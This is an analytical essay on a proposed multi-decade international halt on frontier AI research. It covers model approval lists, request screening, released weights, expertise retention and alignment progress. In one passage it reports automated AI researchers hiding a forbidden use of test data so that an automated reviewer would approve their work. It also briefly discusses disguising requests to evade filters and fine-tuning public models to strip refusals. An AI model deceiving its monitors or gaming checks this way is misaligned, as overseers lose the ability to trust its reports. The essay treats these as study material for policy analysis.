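Models would also make secret projects harder to expose, because fewer people would need to know about them. If each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, a project of three people has about a 3% chance of being exposed that year, and a project of twenty has about an 18% chance. At present a violator needs both experts and chips to do most AI research. Scher writes that once models are good enough, a violator will need only the chips.

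### Controlling which models people can run

One of Scher's remedies is to make AI chips run only approved models. A list of approved models is safer than a ban on particular models, because nobody can reliably prove that a model is unable to do restricted research. A ban on the best models might also have little effect if people moved to the next best. In the week after OpenAI restricted experiments with its Astra models in August 2026, other models took up about 85% of the computing this freed.

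To get a model approved, a developer might remove machine learning research from its training data, train it to refuse requests for help with that research, or try to erase the knowledge with "unlearning" methods. Scher notes that none of these is currently robust. In July 2026 Anthropic described a way to put knowledge with dangerous uses into separate parts of a model that its operator can switch off. This seems easier for a narrow subject such as making a pathogen than for machine learning research, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

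An approved list could therefore leave ordinary users much worse off. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit code to 5% of a new model's training data and require low scores on tests of AI research. Such models would probably program poorly, and millions of people use AI for programming. Inspectors would also struggle to set a safe maximum score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report, finds that AI research abilities are becoming harder to measure.

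The chips would also have to prove which model they were running. The closest precedent is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which Scher acknowledges has a poor record. Here the chips' owner might be a government with strong reasons to defeat the check.

### Screening what models are asked to do

Governments could leave capable models in use and have automated systems check every request and answer for signs of restricted research. Many AI companies already screen for other forbidden uses, so adding this category would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covered everything would be much harder. Running a model takes few chips, so Scher thinks the method would give high confidence only if it covered almost every relevant cluster.

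People could also disguise their requests. Someone who wanted a better optimiser for language models could ask for one that worked on medical scans, or divide the project into small programming tasks that each looked harmless. A filter strict enough to stop patient violators would also block many legitimate programmers.

The models may hide what they are doing. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs by their automated researchers and excluded 2.4% for cheating. In some of the excluded runs, the model had hidden a forbidden step, such as using test data, so that the automated reviewer would approve its method. There is no way to know how many cases the monitoring missed.

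Scher argues that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring researchers. That is true of an agent working alone in a laboratory, but most requests to AI models come from people and often concern their health, work or private lives. Screening all these requests would mean reading the conversations of more people than any programme of interviews with researchers would reach.

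### Why released weights cannot be recalled

Approved lists and screening work only on chips that inspectors monitor. For other chips, governments would have to keep people from getting the weights of models capable of research. They could forbid companies to publish such weights and require better security against theft. Scher doubts that company security would stop a well-resourced state. The American and Chinese governments would not need to steal the weights, because leading developers are under their jurisdiction.

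It is too late to control models that are already public. Anyone may have downloaded the files, passed them on or stored them offline, and no register lists the copies. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot switch off a copy on someone else's.

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and say that governments cannot stop people from using the ones with public weights. Their draft instead limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, so that nobody can improve them much. But further training below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval, and sixteen H100s can do that much in about a week. A group could use that training to make a public model better at research, or to remove its refusals.

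How much expertise would stay public permanently therefore depends on which weights developers release before a halt begins. If open models stay about six months behind closed ones, they will match today's best closed models by the middle of 2027. To prevent this, governments would have to restrict the release of research-capable weights well before they finished negotiating a treaty.

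## What changes over thirty years, and who should keep the expertise?

Released models would preserve much of what machine learning researchers know, but governments would still have to decide which people keep practising. Supporters of a halt want expertise to fade so that a violator would need years to recover it. But they also want some people to keep that expertise: inspectors who can recognise a forbidden experiment, safety researchers who can tell whether a model is dangerous, and people competent to restart development one day.

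Nuclear disarmament raises the same problem. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010) examines "weaponless deterrence", the idea that countries could give up nuclear weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them, so that a country that cheated would gain no lasting advantage. Some experts told Ford that quickly rebuilding today's American designs, with staff who had never built or tested one, "might scarcely be possible at all". Ford treated this as a problem, but Foreign Policy In Focus quoted the passage as a hopeful sign that nuclear knowledge can fade.

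### Three policies

Governments could let all of the expertise lapse by banning both its teaching and its use. A country that complied for decades and then left the halt might need two to five years to relearn how to do very large training runs. But inspectors would lose their skill as fast as everyone else. They could use an old AI model to review suspicious code, but nobody could check its answers. A government that planned to cheat from the start would keep its own experts in practice, so the policy would mainly weaken countries that obeyed. When the halt ended, people with no experience would have to build AI systems more dangerous than any before them.

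A second option is to keep the skill in a small licensed body, much as American weapons laboratories kept theirs through stockpile stewardship. Its staff could practise without an exception to the draft treaty, which allows approved training runs of up to 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100s running at half their peak speed could finish a run of that size in a little over three weeks. The staff would learn what a large run looks like from its logs and power use, though they would see few of the faults that appear on ten thousand chips or more.

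The licensed experts could also break the agreement fastest. Scher and colleagues define "breakout time" as the time between a group starting to build a superintelligence and succeeding. They concede that it may be short under their plan, because the chips would still exist. If governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. If the chips remain, a government could seize the monitored data centres on its own territory. A licensed team with 10,000 H100s could then finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in four to eight months, instead of spending years relearning how. The run would only match the scale of today's largest models, but the team's expertise would remove one of the main delays to building a superintelligence.

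The draft treaty lets its Executive Council cap yearly chip production so that no country can stockpile enough for a quick breakout. Articles VIII and IX set no similar cap on how many trained experts a country may keep.

If the United States and China each had a licensed team, each would worry about the other's. Ford describes the nuclear version of this problem in New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*. In a crisis, the country that expected to rebuild its arsenal more slowly would have a reason to start first, and the country in the lead would have a reason to attack before its rival finished. Keeping the ability to rebuild is even harder to justify for AI, because a rebuilt nuclear arsenal can deter an enemy, but people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone gain nothing from being able to build a second one. A mixed American and Chinese team would reduce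 the suspicion, but it would also teach each country the other's best methods.

A small body would also hold a lot of political power. Almost no one else would be able to judge whether the halt was still necessary, and its members' jobs might depend on the answer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work from civilians to the military, with less openness and a greater risk of AI-assisted coups. A licensed body inside a defence ministry would be such an exemption.

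The last policy is to keep the expertise widely spread through permitted AI work, such as medical models and services built on existing systems. Thousands of people in universities and companies could then criticise the inspectors, and no small group would control the advice to governments. But many more people could do forbidden research, and companies with machine learning staff would have a lasting reason to lobby for an end to the halt.

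A combination looks better than any of the three policies alone. A capable programmer can probably relearn small-scale training within months, and can use old models for instruction, so suppressing that skill would be very burdensome and achieve little. Governments could leave it in ordinary use. Experience of very large runs is scarcer and takes longer to recover, so governments could confine it to a jointly supervised body with a fixed number of staff. Like the other policies, this combination would do little to stop a small group from looking for more efficient methods on legal hardware.

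### The workforce after ten, twenty and thirty years

Retirement would remove experts slowly, since a researcher who is 30 when a halt begins would be 60 after thirty years and might still be working. If the 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies were spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 45, and everyone retired at 65, nobody would retire in the first twenty years, half would still be of working age after thirty, and the last would retire after forty. Most of the 2,500 remaining after thirty years would be badly out of practice, but they could still tell a younger team which mistakes to avoid.

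A second cohort could form only if teaching continues, which Article VIII seems to allow for published methods. Even if only 500 people a year learned to train language models, there would be 15,000 of them after thirty years, three times as many as in the original group. They would have no experience of frontier training, but many useful ideas need only a few chips to test. Under a strict ban on teaching, the youngest person with any lawful training would by then be about 55.

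The licensed body would still have to recruit. With 500 staff who each served for thirty years, it would need about 17 recruits a year. The founders could train them for the first two decades. After that, most new inspectors would learn from people who had never worked at an AI company and knew frontier development only from records and exercises.

### What happens when people stop worrying

A thirty-year halt would outlast seven American presidential terms, and by its end anyone under 48 would have been a child or not yet born when it began. If the halt worked, those people would have seen no disaster. Inspectors would report year after year that they had found little, and their budget would start to look like a waste. Bostrom similarly expects that if a pause comes too early, people will conclude that it was pointless and become less willing to pause again.

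Economic pressure to end the halt could build as fear of AI faded. In a 2026 podcast interview that Reed summarised, the guest was fairly relaxed about growth during a pause, because society could spend years learning to use existing models better. That would make the first years easier, but once businesses had found most of the good uses, further growth from AI would require better models. The halt would then seem most expensive just as its original supporters were retiring.

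The institutions' goals could also change while their names and budgets stayed the same, as happened when the programmes for Soviet weapons scientists moved from creating permanent jobs to funding temporary projects. An inspectorate might start to judge its work by the number of interviews it completed, because it could not count the violations it had missed.

Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban without a formal decision, and that the apparatus built to enforce it could push society toward totalitarianism. An agency would be hard to abolish if it had thirty years of files on researchers and no agreed criteria for closing it.

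### What leftover research adds up to

Some forbidden research would continue throughout the halt. If total effort fell to between 1% and 10% of its former level, as Scher guesses, thirty years would contain as much research as 0.3 to 3 years at full effort. If progress is 3x a year at full effort and proportional to effort, the gain would be 3^0.3 to 3^3, or 1.4x to 27x, which is less than the roughly 100x that the treaty could absorb.

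These gains could be smaller or larger. They would be smaller if good ideas became harder to find. If each doubling of efficiency took 20% more work than the one before, the high figure would fall from 27x to about 13x.

They would be larger if today's researchers mostly duplicate one another's work, because losing most of them would slow progress by less than the share of researchers lost. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) assumes that quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles its speed. If the same rule held for research effort as a whole, 1% of the effort would still produce 10% of the former speed.

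Violators would also lose most of their compute, which might limit them to small-scale improvements. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these amounted to no more than about 100x between 2012 and 2023. AI labour, however, would speed up violators' research.

| Assumption | Gain over thirty years at 1% of effort | At 10% of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Progress proportional to effort, 3x a year at full effort | 1.4x | 27x |
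| Each doubling takes 20% more work than the last | 1.4x | 13x |
| Only small-scale improvements continue | 1.1x | 3.5x |
| Quadrupling effort only doubles speed | 27x | 34,000x |
| AI makes each researcher four times as productive | 3.7x | 530,000x |

Several of these effects would operate at once. If AI quadrupled productivity but only small-scale improvements were possible, the gain would be about 1.7x at 1% of effort and 150x at 10%. The second figure is slightly more than the treaty could absorb. Nobody knows which combination is right, so a treaty body would have to measure progress during the halt. Every few years, it could have the licensed staff try to reach a fixed test score with as little compute as possible, though they would have to keep any better method they found secret.

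The calculation also assumes that enforcement stays equally strict for thirty years. If attention fades and research effort rises from 1% of its former level in the first decade to 5% in the second and 20% in the third, the total gain would be about 17x at the 3x rate, with more than three quarters of the effort falling in the last ten years. At 10x a year, which is closer to recent estimates, the gain would be about 400x. Funding enforcement in the third decade therefore matters more than a very strict start, but today's governments are least able to guarantee that later funding.

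### What other sciences would lose

The ban on chip research could hold back other sciences more than the restrictions on algorithms. Article VIII covers advances in making "AI-relevant chips or chip components". Scher and colleagues note that some of the processes that make these chips also make smartphone chips, so a strict reading would slow progress in ordinary electronics. Climate modellers and chemists would work for decades with computers not much better than today's. Even ten more years of the usual growth in compute per dollar would have given them nearly sixty times as much computing power for the same budget.

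Bostrom emphasises a larger loss, the many deaths that a safe superintelligence might prevent by curing diseases and reversing ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, or nearly 1.9 billion in thirty years at that rate. In Bostrom's models the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. The models count only the interests of people alive today, and Bostrom acknowledges that someone who also cares about future generations could accept a very long delay to reduce the risk of extinction.

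### Would alignment research stall?

The main purpose of a halt is to give alignment researchers time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says the halt should last until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume safely, which could take decades of dedicated research.

Critics reply that time is of limited use without stronger models to study. Bostrom divides safety research into stages. Before a dangerous system exists, researchers can work only with weaker ones and don't know which design will matter, so progress is moderate. Once they have the real system, they can test it in confinement and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and eventually a long period of very slow progress. On this view, researchers would spend the decades of a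 halt in the stage before the windfall.

*Against racing to AGI (2025)* argues for slower development. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next replaces it. A slowdown would give them more time with every generation. A halt would give them thirty years to study the current generation but no newer models to learn from.

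In Gan's model, the time needed for safety research is inversely proportional to its productivity, which nobody has measured. In the main scenario, safety knowledge must cut the danger from the final model by a factor of about 57 to keep the risk of catastrophe near 1% a month. A leading company that devoted all its compute to safety research would need at least 17 months to achieve this. If the research were a twentieth as productive as Gan assumes, it would take nearly 29 years. Gan based the assumed productivity on forecasters' judgements. A halt of several decades makes sense if those forecasters are far too optimistic, but it could also make safety research less productive by depriving researchers of compute and stronger models.

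Supporters of a halt have several answers. One reply in the discussion of *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* calls the claim that alignment research needs larger models "suspect". Researchers would keep existing frontier models, and they understand little of what happens inside them. The guest in Reed's summary argues that experiments on frontier models can only study systems weaker than superintelligence, and wants to supplement them with more theoretical work, which needs few chips.

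Existing models could also do some of the work. Chen and colleagues found that automated researchers could do so on small models, but warn that this success may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

The disagreement is largely about whether an AI can be strong enough to help with the hardest alignment problems and still weak enough for people to control. Critics of a halt think developers could find that level by increasing capabilities in careful steps. Scher and colleagues doubt this because they expect early human-level systems to be too weak to solve the problems quickly, and more capable ones to be too dangerous to build. Even the early systems would be useful only if they were already aligned, or if people could get honest work out of them despite their misalignment.

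This answer complicates their own plan. They also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at advanced capabilities, where people could not recover from a failure. A field that spent thirty years studying today's models could build an excellent record without encountering those problems. One of the conditions they suggest for lifting the halt is a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI, so somebody would still have to build stronger models before anyone could be certain the methods worked.

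How governments lifted the halt would matter a great deal. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports Ord's worry that a moratorium could let compute accumulate and leave many developers just below the threshold, ready to race when it ends. Leftover research would add to the problem, because a 27x gain in efficiency would let a run of 10^26 FLOP do what takes 2.7 × 10^27 today. The reply to *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* points out that nobody proposes removing all the limits at once. Governments could raise the compute threshold tenfold, study the resulting models for a few years and then decide whether to raise it again. Somebody would have to make that judgement each time, and by then the youngest people who had worked on a frontier model would be in their mid-fifties, except for any the licensed body had trained.
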